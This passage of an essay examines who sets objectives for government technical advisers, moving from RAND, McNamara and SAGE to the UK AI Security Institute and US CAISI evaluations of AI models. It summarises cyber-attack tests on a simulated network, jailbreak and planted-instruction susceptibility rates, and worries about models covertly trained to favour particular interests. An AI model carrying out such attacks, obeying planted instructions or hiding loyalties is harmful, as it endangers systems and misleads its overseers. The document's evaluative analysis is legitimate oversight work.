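After the inquiries, the minister moved the centre to another building and set out its independence in a ministerial regulation, according to a statement published by WODC (2019). He also promised to clarify the line between helpful advice and improper influence, which the inquiries had found was sometimes unclear. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid (2025) was still applying the regulation in June 2025.

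The Dutch national code of conduct for researchers requires independence in the design, conduct and reporting of research, but "not necessarily in the choice of research topic and research question". *Policy research under pressure* takes this to mean that officials may decide what researchers study but not how. This is close to the neutral adviser rule and to OpenAI's arrangement, in which OpenAI sets the scope of the work and outside teams apply their own methods.

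If the British survey is right, clients influence a study's conclusions most through the questions it asks. A ministry could therefore follow the Dutch code and still make an unwelcome finding less likely. One person told the third inquiry that officials hadn't wanted a study to include certain questions because the answers might be unfavourable and politically sensitive.

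## Two histories of government advice: nuclear forces and the pandemic

The Dutch code of conduct lets officials choose the research question as long as researchers choose the method. The economists who advised the American military in the 1950s thought an adviser working on these terms would often do useless work. Many of them worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California that the Air Force paid to study its problems. Charles Hitch, who ran RAND's economics department, thought technical advice usually goes wrong before anyone starts to calculate.

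### The criterion problem

RAND's analysts practised operations research, which McKean (1953), in *Sub-Optimization Criteria and Operations Research*, defined as using scientific method to choose among alternative means to an end. Every such study needs a criterion for ranking the options. Hitch (1953), in *Sub-Optimization in Operations Problems*, complained that analysts usually adopted the first plausible criterion that came to mind, or tried several and let a commander compromise among the results. He thought calculating with the wrong criterion amounted to answering the wrong question. He called this the criterion problem, and it is much the same as the specification problem an evaluator faces with a minister's sentence about weapons.

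Hitch (1956), in *Professor Koopman on Fallacies*, gave an example from submarine warfare. A navy has to arrange warships around merchant ships, and someone proposes to judge each arrangement by the probability that it keeps submarines from getting through. The best plan by that test is probably to keep every ship in harbour. If the navy rules that out, the plan that scores best is to pack the warships so tightly around a few convoys that too little cargo may cross the Atlantic. Hitch advised distrusting any criterion that needs restriction after restriction to prevent absurd results. A safety test that an AI model could pass by refusing to answer anything would have the same fault.

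Under the neutral adviser rule, the client should pick the criterion because it expresses what the client wants. Hitch listed this among the fallacies of his profession and called it "authorititis". A client who picks the criterion is defining the problem, he said, and no self-respecting scientist would allow that in his own field. He also criticized analysts who calculated results under every criterion they could think of and gave the client all of them. The client then has to choose among plausible but conflicting answers, and is more confused than before. Carrier's proposal that advisers prepare several policy packages would have to avoid this problem.

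In Hitch's experience, results depended far more on the choice of criterion than on the mathematical model, although analysts spent their time arguing about models. He found it hard to think of a study whose conclusions didn't depend heavily on the criterion. He offered this as an impression and gave no count of studies.

McKean described the division of labour more gently. The client can describe general objectives, but the researcher "must and should select the proximate criterion", the measurable stand-in for what the client really wants. In his example, a machinery firm comparing ways to deliver parts wants profits, but nobody can fully trace how each method affects them, so the researcher might look for the cheapest way to deliver within a set time. McKean knew that economists often give conditional advice instead, telling voters which policy suits which objective, but he pointed out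 that the economist still has to decide which consequences the voters are interested in.

Hitch made a more general argument in *On the Choice of Objectives in Systems Studies* (1960). He denied any essential difference between means and ends, a view close to Dewey's. Protecting a convoy is an end for the captain who arranges the warships but a means for the admiral who has to supply an army in Europe. Hitch concluded that analysts must help clarify objectives, and that they may be unable to help with a narrow problem unless they also contribute to the wider one.

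The convoy example supports only part of this. Any admiral would agree that keeping the ships in harbour is a silly answer, because he wants the cargo to arrive. An analyst who points this out is using the admiral's wider aim to correct a narrower one, which a neutral adviser can do. It is harder to say how many sailors' lives an extra shipload of cargo is worth, and admirals might disagree. Knowing a lot about submarines doesn't entitle an analyst to settle that question, but he does settle it if he picks a criterion that combines cargo and lives in one score.

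Quade (1981) raised this objection in *Objectives, Constraints, and Alternatives*, a handbook chapter for analysts. Quade had given informal advice on method to the RAND study of air bases described below, and he agreed with Hitch that clients rarely arrive with clear objectives. He thought experienced analysts should be glad of this, because objectives fixed at the start tend to be bad ones. An official who asks where to put a new medical centre may really want people to be healthier, and several small clinics might do more for that. But Quade also cited another analyst, Hatry, who objected to studies that reduce several aims to one measure of effectiveness. Hatry argued that the weights in such a measure are value judgements that belong in politics, and that decision-makers seldom see or understand them. He wanted analysts to show the main trade-offs instead, an approach close to one that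 Hitch had called a fallacy.

### RAND and the bomber bases

In the early 1950s the Air Force was deciding where to keep the bombers that would attack the Soviet Union in a nuclear war. RAND's study of this question is probably its most famous. People often say that the analysts were asked where to build overseas bases cheaply, and instead answered the better question of whether the bombers would survive long enough to take off.

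The documents support a milder version. RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956) says the work began in the summer of 1951 "to answer questions posed by the Air Staff", the Air Force's headquarters planners. It describes the work as a study of how well the force would perform under atomic attack, so the planners may have asked about survival from the beginning. But RAND wrote the report five years later, when the vulnerability of the bases had become the study's main finding, and didn't quote the original questions.

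In *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases*, Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues (1954) named two objectives. They wanted to apply their analysis to the bombing force planned for 1956 to 1961, and to work out how bases should be analyzed. The second objective gave them room to choose the criterion for judging bases.

The team started from an existing Air Force plan. About 1,600 medium bombers and reconnaissance aircraft would wait on bases in the United States, and once a war began, nearly all the combat-ready medium bombers would move to about 70 overseas bases. The team compared this plan with four others. Two of these also had the bombers operate from overseas bases in wartime. The other two kept the bombers based in the United States. In one, the bombers refuelled in the air, and in the other, they landed briefly at overseas airfields to refuel.

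Wohlstetter (1958), in *Systems Analysis Versus Systems Design*, later explained how the team had moved from narrow criteria to a broader one. One early criterion was the number of targets the bombers could destroy if the Soviet Union defended itself but never attacked their bases. Another was the number of bombers that would survive an attack on the ground. He illustrated the flaw in the second by imagining an air force that took its bombers apart and buried them under concrete in the Antarctic, where they would survive but be no use against the enemy. The team therefore looked for the system that would destroy the most targets for a fixed budget, allowing for both Soviet attacks and Soviet defences.

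| Criterion | System that does best | What the criterion leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of reaching the targets, if nobody attacks the bases | Bombers stationed overseas, close to the targets | Bombers destroyed on the ground |
| Bombers that survive an attack | Bombers in the United States, refuelled in the air | Whether the budget still buys enough striking power |
| Targets destroyed for a fixed budget, allowing for attack and defence | Bombers in the United States, refuelled on the ground overseas | Whether the force makes war less likely |

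Wohlstetter and colleagues recommended the system in the third row. The other two rows follow from the costs and losses they reported. Bombers cost more the farther they fly, and refuelling them all in the air made the bases safer but drastically cut the force's total striking power. The Air Force's original plan came last because the team expected most of the bombers to be seriously damaged before they could take off.

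So the analysts chose the criterion, and that choice determined the recommendation, as Hitch would have predicted. Even so, this looks more like the convoy case than one in which analysts took over the client's authority. The Air Force already wanted bombers that could reach their targets during a war. Its planners also followed the work closely. RAND's staff reported that General Vandenberg, the head of the Air Force, asked them to speed up the work in 1952, and that they briefed the Air Staff extensively on the results. The Air Staff wrote its own analysis of the study in 1953, and by 1954 its plans were moving towards the system the team preferred.

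RAND's staff also left the client to decide whether the country needed more or fewer bombers, writing in 1956 that they had nothing to contribute on that question. They had found that at every budget they studied, it was vital to spend about 5% on ensuring that a significant part of the force would survive. This is the kind of conditional advice Carrier recommends, since it holds whatever budget the client chooses. But in the same document they rejected a popular way of choosing the size of the force, which was to match the Soviet Union plane for plane. They argued that matching was irrelevant to deterrence because a large force without protection would tempt the other side to strike first.

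### Objectives missing from the calculation

Wohlstetter generalised from this work that "one man's means is another man's objective." An engineer might have to design a radar that scans 70 degrees to each side. He treats that angle as a fixed goal, but a narrower scan might do if somebody else builds a fighter that turns more tightly. Wohlstetter accepted that a contractor has to take such goals as given or he will never finish anything, but he thought the Air Force and its analysts should keep questioning them, because each goal is meant to serve a wider one.

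He considered deterrence the Air Force's most important objective, but admitted that studies usually mentioned it in the preface and seldom came back to it. The analysts instead calculated how well a force would fight once a war had started.

He used invented figures to show why this matters. If the United States strikes first, a force based overseas destroys three-quarters of the Soviet bombers, and a force based at home destroys only one-quarter. If the Soviet Union strikes first, the overseas force loses three-quarters of its aircraft and can retaliate only weakly, while the home force does nearly as well as before. The overseas force is better for winning a war that the United States starts, and the home force is better for deterring one that the Soviet Union might start. Someone has to decide which purpose the bombers should serve, because that isn't an engineering question.

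The comparison left out some effects. The 1954 summary treats foreign politics mainly as a limit on which bases would be available, and concludes that cost and effectiveness could decide between overseas and domestic systems. People who lived beside a refuelling airfield in an allied country might have wanted the risk to them included, since the airfield gave the Soviet Union a reason to bomb them. The flood engineers' table omitted the farmers' drowned fields in the same way. The team did notice other gaps. *A Little Answer and Some Big Questions for the Target Systems Analysis*, a RAND memo, points out that the value of a set of bases depends partly on where the targets are, a question left to another group.

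The study is better evidence about specification than about independence. The Air Force paid for it and still received an unwelcome finding about its plan. But the remedy was cheap by military standards and would keep Air Force bombers at the centre of American strategy. A recommendation to give the job and the money to the Navy would have been a harder test of independence.

### How much destruction is enough

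In 1961 Robert McNamara became Secretary of Defense and brought Hitch into the Pentagon to reform its budgeting. Analysts there set up what became the Systems Analysis Office, which Alain Enthoven led as an assistant secretary from 1965 to 1969. Unlike RAND, the office was part of the department that made the decisions and answered to McNamara, so its staff weren't external advisers. But like RAND's analysts, they had to turn a leader's broad aim into a number.

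The aim was to deter a Soviet nuclear attack. The specification, "assured destruction", required American forces to be able to destroy 20 to 25% of the Soviet population and 50% of Soviet industry after absorbing a surprise attack. Enthoven and his colleague K. Wayne Smith described the reasoning in a 1971 book, *How Much Is Enough?*, which the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* summarises. The first three columns below give their estimates, and the last two show what each extra hundred warheads adds.

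| Warheads delivered (one megaton each, or equivalent) | Soviet population killed | Soviet industry destroyed | Added deaths, as a share of the population | Added industrial damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15% (about 37 million people) | 59% | 15 points | 59 points |
| 200 | 21% (about 52 million) | 72% | 6 points | 13 points |

The second hundred warheads would kill 40% as many people as the first hundred (6 / 15) and do 22% as much damage to industry (13 / 59). Enthoven and Smith reported that returns fell sharply relative to cost beyond 200 warheads.

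They also wrote that the standard was a "judgment reached by the Secretary of Defense", and that the President, Congress and apparently the public had accepted it. By this account, everyone followed the neutral adviser rule. The analysts drew the curve, and McNamara decided how much destruction would deter the Soviet Union. A suspicious reader might think that the analysts found the point where the curve flattened and called that point the goal, and that McNamara then used the result to turn down the Air Force's requests for more weapons.

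The figures can help test part of the second reading. If returns fall away after 200 warheads, a goal taken from that point on the curve would be to kill about 21% of the population, which is inside the official range. The industrial figure fits much less well. Two hundred warheads destroy 72% of industry, so a goal copied from the same point would have been near 70%, but the standard requires only 50%. The first hundred warheads already destroy more than that, while killing 20% of the population takes about 183 on a straight line between the two rows. Killing 25% takes more than 200, and at least 267 if each additional hundred adds no more deaths than the second did. The industrial half of the standard therefore had no effect on the size of the force once the population half was in place.

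William Kaufmann, one of McNamara's senior aides, gave direct testimony for the other part of the suspicious reading, that McNamara wanted a way to refuse the Air Force. In 1962 McNamara had proposed aiming at Soviet forces instead of cities, and Air Force commanders responded by asking for some 10,000 Minuteman missiles. In a 1996 interview quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD* (2001), Kaufmann remembered McNamara repeatedly asking him, "What's the ceiling on this thing?" Destroying cities and factories takes far fewer weapons than destroying protected missile silos, so the new standard supplied a ceiling. Kaufmann called the standard "a white lie" and "a device to try to fend off the Air Force, primarily".

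The same article describes the percentages as arbitrary, which is evidence against the idea that the analysts derived the goal from their curve. None of these sources is disinterested. Kaufmann was speaking more than thirty years later, the magazine represents supporters of the service that lost the argument, and Enthoven and Smith had good reason to present the big judgement as their boss's.

Each account is probably partly right. McNamara made the decision, as Enthoven and Smith said, but he was considering budgets as well as deterrence. Limiting what the armed forces spend is part of a defence secretary's job, so this doesn't make the standard illegitimate, but it does mean that deterrence, the stated objective, was only one of his objectives. An analyst who worked out only what would deter the Soviet Union might have produced a number McNamara couldn't use. A government could choose a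 pass mark for AI models in the same way, because it needs a point at which arguments about further testing end.

A second decision, less visible than the percentages, had more effect on how many weapons the country bought. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that McNamara's staff planned to give each of the three parts of the nuclear force (bombers, land-based missiles and submarines) enough warheads to deliver the equivalent of 400 megatons. The total, 1,200 megatons, was about six times what it took to kill 21% of the population, so any one part could have met the standard if the other two had failed completely. This is a choice about how sure to be, of the kind Rudner described, and the "20 to 25%" standard doesn't specify it. If McNamara approved the plan without being able to judge how much redundancy was sensible, his staff had the real authority over that part of the decision.

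The standard's percentages were used to judge whether the force was big enough, not to choose its targets. Other people wrote the war plans. General Russell Dougherty, a former head of the bomber and missile command, told the magazine that planners never aimed at cities, although attacks on military targets would have killed tens of millions of people nearby.

One advantage of the standard was that outsiders could see it. McNamara put the figures in his annual statements to Congress, and people argued about them at the time. Hatry objected to value judgements hidden in a formula where no politician will find them. But a member of Congress who thought 10% of the population was plenty, or that counting in this way was monstrous, knew which number to dispute. The threefold insurance was harder to challenge because it looked like a technical engineering decision.

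### SAGE and the British government

In the second history, advisers waited for a clear objective during an emergency. The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) brings scientists together to advise the British government in a crisis. SAGE was partly external during the COVID-19 pandemic. Its chairs, Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, and Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, worked for the government, but many of the scientists who attended came from universities and were not paid for attending.

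The government's action plan of 3 March 2020 had four parts: contain, delay, research and mitigate. These are actions rather than objectives, so an adviser can't tell from them how many deaths the government would accept to keep schools open, or whether it wanted to stop the epidemic or only slow it down. Later that month ministers asked people to stay at home, protect the National Health Service and save lives. That is closer to an objective, but it doesn't specify how much the country should give up to achieve it.

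The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, led by the former judge Heather Hallett, published its report on core decision-making and political governance in November 2025. It found that SAGE had given high-quality advice at great speed, but that the government's failure to state clear objectives had limited how effective the advice could be. This is the opposite of the problem the neutral adviser rule is meant to prevent, and the rule gives advisers little guidance when nobody has set the objectives.

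Sometimes the scientists supplied a working objective themselves. On 16 March 2020 Neil Ferguson, an epidemiologist who attended SAGE, and his colleagues at Imperial College London published a paper comparing mitigation, which would slow the epidemic without stopping it, with suppression, which would push infections down and keep them low. Even under the best mitigation, they expected about 250,000 deaths in Great Britain and at least eight times as many patients needing intensive care as hospitals could take. They concluded that suppression was the only viable strategy at the time, but said they hadn't considered the ethical or economic implications of either strategy.

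Those two statements are hard to reconcile. "Viable" has to mean viable for some purpose, and here the purpose was evidently to keep hospitals from being overwhelmed and to avoid deaths on that scale. Nearly everyone in Britain probably shared that purpose, and Pamuk accepts that advisers may rely on the public's values in that situation. The ministers also said they wanted to protect the health service. But intensive-care capacity had become the test of whether a policy was viable, partly because modellers could calculate it, whereas they had no comparable figure for a year of lost schooling.

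By the autumn SAGE was presenting its advice more like an honest broker. On 21 September 2020 it gave ministers a shortlist of measures to consider, including a "circuit-breaker", a short lockdown to bring infections down. SAGE warned in its minutes of catastrophic consequences if the government didn't act. It also noted that every measure would do some harm, and that policymakers would have to consider economic analysis alongside the epidemiology. Whatever influence SAGE had, ministers could turn its suggestions down. On 22 September Boris Johnson, the prime minister, announced earlier closing times for pubs and asked people to work from home if they could, but he didn't order a circuit-breaker. England's second national lockdown began on 5 November.

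The government's questions also affected which scenarios the modellers described. In December 2021 the journalist Fraser Nelson asked Graham Medley, who chaired SAGE's modelling subgroup, why its scenarios for the new Omicron variant didn't include one in which the variant was milder. Medley answered that modellers generally modelled what officials asked for, and that a scenario in which ministers had nothing to decide wouldn't inform a decision. This approach is sensible when a government is planning for trouble, but members of the public who saw only the published scenarios could easily have taken them for the full range of what scientists expected.

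### Who was responsible for "the science"

In the spring of 2020 ministers said repeatedly that they were following the science. Whitty told the Inquiry in November 2023 that he and Vallance had at first been pleased, because the phrase seemed to show that the government took science seriously. They soon came to regard it as a millstone, because it blurred the line between their technical advice and the ministers' political decisions. Both people who hated the restrictions and people who thought they had come too late could blame the scientists.

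Rishi Sunak, chancellor during the pandemic, also thought the line had blurred, but he blamed the government for giving scientists so much power. He told the Spectator this in August 2022, adding that the government's public script had been never to acknowledge the trade-offs of lockdown. Medley replied that the government had held the power all along, so Sunak was criticising his own colleagues. Medley is right that the government had formal authority, but Sunak's complaint is about real authority. A minister who sees a model's results but can't question its assumptions may not feel free to reject the scientists' advice, even if he has the legal power to do so.

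Ministers also followed the science selectively. In August 2020 Sunak's department subsidised restaurant meals through Eat Out to Help Out, a scheme to help the hospitality trade. Vallance told the Inquiry that the scientific advisers hadn't known about the scheme before ministers announced it. Sunak answered that they had several weeks after the announcement to object before it started, and hadn't raised it with him. Both accounts can be true, and in both, ministers adopted a policy that their scientists hadn't recommended.

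Johnson told the Inquiry that he took responsibility for the government's decisions, and the Inquiry judged that all four UK governments had done too little, too late. But his accepting responsibility three years afterwards was of limited use to voters. When ministers said at the time that they were following the science, they suggested that they had no choices to make. This gave the public no reason to ask what ministers were trying to achieve, and gave ministers less reason to work out their aims.

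Two famous cases can't show how often governments hand over unclear objectives, because when a minister gives clear instructions and the advice works, there is usually no inquiry or book about it. The cases do refute the claim that leaders always set the objectives before technical work begins. They leave open whether the advisers' own values changed the outcome, since nobody can rerun 1962 or March 2020 with different analysts. Most of the testimony also comes from people whose reputations depend on where the line between advice and decision is drawn.

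## AI evaluators who work for governments

British ministers ask their own staff at the AI Security Institute whether an AI model could help someone attack a computer network. The institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. Neither is strictly an external technical adviser, because both are outside the AI companies but, like McNamara's analysts in the Pentagon, inside the government.

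Outside organizations do some of the evaluation work. Scale AI agreed to test models for CAISI's predecessor, and CAISI's cyber tests use exercises from Arizona State University and Carnegie Mellon University. The International AI Safety Report differs because independent experts write it for many governments at once. People expect all of these bodies to be neutral, whoever employs their staff.

### What the minister fixed in London

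Before the change of name, the British staff described choosing for themselves which dangers to test for. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists four areas: misuse (chemical, biological and cyber), effects on society such as the manipulation of people's beliefs, AI systems that act without much human oversight, and the strength of developers' safeguards. The staff had looked for the risks with the greatest potential for harm, and argued that outside evaluators earn trust partly by choosing independently which risks to evaluate. Under the neutral adviser rule, the minister makes that choice.

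On 14 February 2025, the UK government's press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (2025) announced that the newly renamed AI Security Institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" but on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. In the same release, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later he told Parliament that the new name better reflected what the team had always done, and that his department dealt with bias elsewhere, mentioning a scheme called the Fairness Innovation Challenge (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

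The staff's earlier list partly supports him, because it included weapons and cyber-attacks and didn't mention bias by name. But it also included whether AI gives people safe and beneficial advice, which is hard to describe as national security. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* quotes Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, who thought the government was pivoting away from safety. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* presents the change as a turn towards military uses of AI and warns that the models could themselves threaten national security.

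Whatever its merits, the decision follows the neutral adviser rule. An elected minister set the scope, and the staff no longer had to decide what counts as discrimination. But a good result now means less, because a model could pass every test the institute runs and still treat job applicants unfairly.

Kyle's list left the staff to specify nearly everything. In *Early lessons* they had already begun to identify capability thresholds, and they hoped to define in advance which test results would count as crossing one. They thought the science was too immature for anyone to certify a model as safe.

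They were also trying out three tiers of testing. Quick automated tests come first, and only a worrying or surprising result leads to work by human experts, which can take several weeks. The staff admit that the quick tests have low accuracy and that they don't yet know how often these would miss a dangerous model. They face Rudner's choice between two errors when they decide, before any minister has seen a result, how worrying it must be for the experts to start. A high threshold saves the institute time but means it misses more.

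### Three ways to score a simulated attack

The institute's best-known cyber test is a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attack on it takes 32 steps, from looking around the network to taking it over completely, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The model being tested starts with access to the network and can process up to 100 million tokens, the chunks of text that language models read and write.

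The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, also had 10 attempts.

| Measure | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview | What a minister might conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that finished all 32 steps | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | AI can now carry out a whole attack, which it couldn't do before |
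| Average steps finished | 16 (50%) | 22 (69%) | AI is improving, but not suddenly |
| Finishes at least 80% of attempts | No | No | AI isn't yet reliable enough to worry about |

Mythos Preview's ten attempts add up to about 220 steps, of which the three complete attempts account for 96. The other seven averaged about 18 steps, barely more than Opus 4.6's average. Most of the newer model's six-step lead therefore comes from the three attempts it completed. The average also counts every step equally, although TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* says that later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge.

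Counting completions also has a weakness, because each model made only ten attempts. If the two models were equally good and three of their twenty attempts succeeded, all three successes would belong to Mythos Preview about one time in ten by chance. The case for a real difference is stronger than that suggests, because no earlier model had finished either.

An 80% standard would suit someone deciding whether to rely on a tool, but it makes less sense for an attacker who can try again. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success and the attempts are independent, five attempts give an 83% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7⁵). A real company might notice the first failure and shut the attacker out, but the simulated network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. For this reason, the institute said it couldn't be sure how Mythos Preview would do against a well-defended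 system.

In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the AI Security Institute applies the 80% standard to a separate set of shorter tasks, not to this network. It estimates how long a task can be, in a human expert's time, before a model's success rate falls below 80%. Mythos Preview succeeded in every attempt at the six longest tasks, each of which would take an expert at least eight hours. A minister who asked for "80% reliability" would therefore get an alarming answer from the shorter tasks and a reassuring one from the network. Even a later version of Mythos Preview finished "The Last Ones" in only 6 of 10 attempts, which is below the standard.

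The shorter tasks also have a limit of 2.5 million tokens. The staff say openly that this understates what models can do. They keep the limit because it makes results comparable over time, and because without it the models succeed so often that nobody could calculate the measure. The limit suits a minister who wants to know how fast AI is improving, but not one who wants to know what an attacker could do this month.

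In November 2025 the institute estimated that task length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised that estimate to 4.7 months. Over two years, task length would grow 8-fold at the first rate and about 34-fold at the second.

The institute published the completions, the averages and the limits of the test, so readers can apply whichever standard they like. It then went beyond facts about means by telling organisations to install security updates and control access to their systems, and by calling investment in cyber defence "vital". This fits easily within Carrier's model of conditional advice, because anyone who doesn't want intruders should update their software, and ministers had already said they wanted to protect people from cyber-attacks. A recommendation on whether Anthropic should release the model would be harder to defend, because people disagree about how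 valuable a delay would be.

### The White House asks about Chinese models

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House chose whose models CAISI would examine and one of the faults it would look for. The plan, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), directs CAISI to study leading Chinese models "for alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship" and to publish the evaluations as appropriate. Steptoe's *National Security and the AI Action Plan* lists other subjects that national-security testing might cover, including biosecurity, deepfakes and the use of foreign AI in the United States.

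The plan also required NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its framework for managing AI risks. CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* points out that the framework doesn't specifically mention misinformation.

The first evaluation appeared on 30 September 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. No standard test for party censorship existed, so CAISI made its own, as Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* reports. These were the main findings:

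- The best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model.
- DeepSeek's most secure model went along with 94% of openly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round safeguards. The American models went along with 8%.
- Agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to obey malicious instructions planted in their work.
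- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading party narratives as the American ones.

The news release gives no rates for the last finding, and "four times as many" could mean 8% against 2% or 80% against 20%.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in the same release that the findings showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI had tested one Chinese company's products, which is weak evidence about French or Korean models. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quotes a Republican congressman, Darin LaHood, who hoped the report would win support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices. Politicians are entitled to draw such conclusions, but printing Lutnick's above the staff's results makes it harder for readers to tell the two apart.

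The general finding that DeepSeek lagged depends on which American model it is compared with. The count below comes from a table CAISI published in December 2025, which gives scores on eight benchmarks for several of the same models.

| American model | Benchmarks on which DeepSeek V3.1 scored higher |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 of 8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 3 of 8 |
| gpt-oss | 6 of 8 |

GPT-5 and Opus 4 are closed models, which customers can use only through a company's service. OpenAI's gpt-oss and DeepSeek V3.1 are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. For a government that wants to know which country has the best AI, GPT-5 is the right comparison. A hospital that has to keep its data on its own computers can't use GPT-5, so it would compare DeepSeek with gpt-oss. DeepSeek scored higher on everything except the two cyber benchmarks, though some of the differences were small. CAISI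 included both kinds of model, but its headline addressed which country has the best AI.

In the same December evaluation, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and the results varied widely with the language of the questions. When CAISI asked in Chinese, the model's answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points on average. In English they agreed with 7%, and in Spanish and Arabic with very few. A single overall score would not have described what users see in any of these languages. CAISI also warned readers not to compare the new scores with September's, because it had added questions to the test.

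### How many months behind

CAISI later began to express the gap between countries as a time lag. CAISI (2026) concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models. Based on DeepSeek's own figures, it was about two months behind.

CAISI and DeepSeek had each chosen their own benchmarks. CAISI had committed to its list before seeing the results, and some of its tests were private, so DeepSeek couldn't have trained a model on their answers. Those are good reasons to trust CAISI's figure more, but they don't show that its list measures what matters.

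To turn scores into months, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations. Each model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals the model's ability. CAISI gives equal weight to five subjects: cyber, software, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, and looks for the date when American models reached the same ability as the model being evaluated.

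A simple average of the published scores is cruder than CAISI's method, but it shows roughly how the weights affect the gap between models. Across the nine benchmarks, Claude Opus 4.6 averages 76.9% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 72.1%, a gap of 4.8 points. If each subject gets equal weight instead, the averages are 70.7% and 63.1%, a gap of nearly 8 points. The gap grows because mathematics, where DeepSeek did slightly better, has three benchmarks that now share one subject's weight. Abstract reasoning has only one benchmark, which now gets a whole subject's weight, and DeepSeek scored 46% on it to Opus 4.6's 63%.

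Weighting subjects equally is reasonable, since three similar mathematics contests shouldn't count three times. But it also treats abstract puzzles as being as important as cyber-attacks, a judgement the White House never made. Hatry's complaint about weights that politicians seldom see applies here, although CAISI did publish its weights.

The measured lag also depends on which ability is tested. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the Chinese model, released in June 2026, matched an American model from six months earlier in overall ability and one from four months earlier in cyber ability. Similarly, the AI Security Institute found that an open-weight model trailed by four months on the institute's short cyber tasks and by seven on its simulated networks.

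CAISI's later reports include choices and findings that do not help to show that American AI dominates, which is some evidence against the suspicion that its staff made whatever choices would please Lutnick. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to use than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks, although the 2025 news release had said that DeepSeek's models cost more. When it tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, it used a prompt supplied by the developer, without which the scores would have been 5–10% lower. It also reported that none of the publicly available hijacking attacks had worked on GLM-5.2.

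An assessment's wording can reflect a government's priorities even when every result is right. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on "The Last Ones". Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) opens by saying that the model performed significantly below the most capable models. It averaged 17 steps, against 28.5 for the leading American models. The assessment later adds that Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts and can attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems".

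The British institute had described Mythos Preview's ability in almost the same words in April and called it a step up. The opening about Kimi K3 suits a government following a race between countries. A government worried about criminals might have begun with the single success, because Moonshot planned to release the model's weights within days, and nobody can take back a model once people have downloaded it.

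### Whether the tests measure the danger

In *Measuring What Matters*, Andrew Bean and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models to see whether each measured the ability it was supposed to measure. Only about 16% of the studies used statistical methods to compare models. Readers of the others couldn't tell whether a gap such as three completions against none was due to chance.

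In *Safetywashing*, Richard Ren and colleagues (2024) compared models' general ability scores with their scores on safety benchmarks. On many of these benchmarks, more capable models also scored as safer. A developer could therefore report progress on safety when it had only built a more capable model. A government that set a pass mark on such a benchmark might approve the most powerful models first.

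The British institute uses what it calls risk modelling. Its staff write down a path from a capability to a real harm, then design tests for points on the path. *Early lessons* says they can't turn test results into an assessment of risk without this. Where a direct test would be dangerous, they use a substitute and ask specialists whether it is a good one. If the institute published its risk models, outsiders could dispute the path as well as the score, but the staff say the details often involve highly sensitive information about attackers. That is a sensible reason for secrecy, but it means few people can check the most important judgement.

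### Bias in the government's own favour

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* objects to relying only on evaluators inside the executive branch. Officials now use AI models to draft memos and summarise bills, and somebody could train such a model to favour a particular person's or group's interests in ways that are hard to detect. CAISI and the security agencies have strong reasons to look for a model that secretly favours China or its own developer, but much less reason to look for one that favours the president, whom they ultimately work for.

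The White House would not have to ask for such a model. The executive branch grants licences to export chips, enforces competition law and buys AI. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with four AI companies worth up to $200 million each. The foundation argues that companies that depend on the government in these ways learn to guess what it would like. It proposes an evaluator that answers to Congress, perhaps within the Government Accountability Office, which already audits federal programmes.

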